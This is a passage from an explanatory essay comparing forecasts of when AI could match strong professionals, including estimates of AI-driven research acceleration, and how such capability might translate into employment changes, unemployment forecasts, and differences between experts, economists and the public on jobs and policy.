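In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast when an AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to outperform them on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

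The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it, the chance by 2050 is about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%, and the date by which the experts consider it as likely as not is in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects this much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

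The forecast's main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating. But METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, which means that much of the forecast depends on one uncertain estimate.

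Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the acceleration will go so far. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself many times over with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it can. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about ten years before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to match strong professionals.

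Both groups of forecasters have made errors, in opposite directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate later revised to about 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were probably too cautious about 2026. They predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 hours before it closed. This gives some reason to expect faster AI progress than the panel does, but one software benchmark is poor evidence about office jobs in general.

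### From capability to employment

An AI that can do a job doesn't eliminate it until an employer uses it instead of a person. Suppose AI could do 60% of an industry's work (again with invented numbers). Law and professional rules allow it to do 80% of that, it is cheaper than people for 70% of what remains, and employers have adopted it for half of the cases where it would pay. The reduction in labor needed per unit of output is

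0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.168

or about 17%. If lower prices raise sales by 10%, employment falls by 8.5%. If sales rise by more than about 20%, employment grows.

An AI system could meet the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's question while costing five times as much as a person. Few employers would replace an accountant with software at that price, although they might pay it for work that has to be finished overnight. The cost would probably fall later, but AI could meet the definition well before it becomes a cheap substitute.

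The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting only modest growth from much better AI. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Others mentioned shortages of chips and power, and the time it takes to build data centers.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because it still lacks basic learning abilities.

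Short-term forecasts do not show a sharp rise in unemployment. A forecasting panel reported by Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects US unemployment of about 4.4% from the end of 2026 through mid-2027. The most pessimistic quarter of the panel expects about 4.7%. These forecasts could be accurate even if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research in 2027, because a few companies can automate their own research long before most employers reorganize.

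Businesses may adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies if it becomes good enough to help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to use electric motors well, but an AI that works like a remote employee could use the same email, documents and software as the person it replaces. It could also write the code that connects it to a company's older systems. Licensing rules, liability and physical construction would still slow adoption.

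This makes the economists' forecast for rapid progress look surprisingly mild. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches their current cost and reliability, and employers have another 20 years to adopt it. The forecast participation rate of 55% in 2050 would then require strict rules, a strong preference for human workers or a great deal of new work that AI can't do. The economists' 80% range for that scenario runs from 45.5% to 61%, so they allowed for both a dramatic decline and almost no change.

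*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of economic forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists don't. The survey by Karger and colleagues provides more direct evidence, which contradicts that explanation. Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it. However, moderate progress falls well short of AGI, so economists and AI researchers could still disagree about the most extreme outcomes.

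### Whether experts and the public disagree

In Pew's comparison, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs was 25 percentage points higher among the public than among AI experts. Both groups answered the same question at about the same time, so the gap reflects a real disagreement. Some of it may arise because 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

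It is less clear that the public disagrees with economists. Economists' overall forecast for labor force participation in 2030 was half a percentage point lower than their forecast assuming slow AI progress, which suggests that they expect AI to reduce participation slightly. An economist with that view could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that AI will decrease job opportunities.

When Karger and colleagues asked for numbers, members of the public forecast a slightly smaller fall in participation than economists did. The public forecasters came from an online panel, saw historical data and had hours to think, so their answers may differ from those Quinnipiac's respondents would have given. The data may also have kept their forecasts close to the current figure. Even so, the 70% who expect fewer opportunities do not necessarily all expect a collapse.

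The two groups disagreed more about what the government should do. A majority of the public (57%) supported a job guarantee, but only 14% of economists did. Support for a universal basic income was closer, at 48% of the public and 37% of economists. Economists most favored retraining, which 72% supported. They expected it to raise participation by about one percentage point if AI progress is rapid, offsetting about a quarter of the fall they attributed to AI by 2050.
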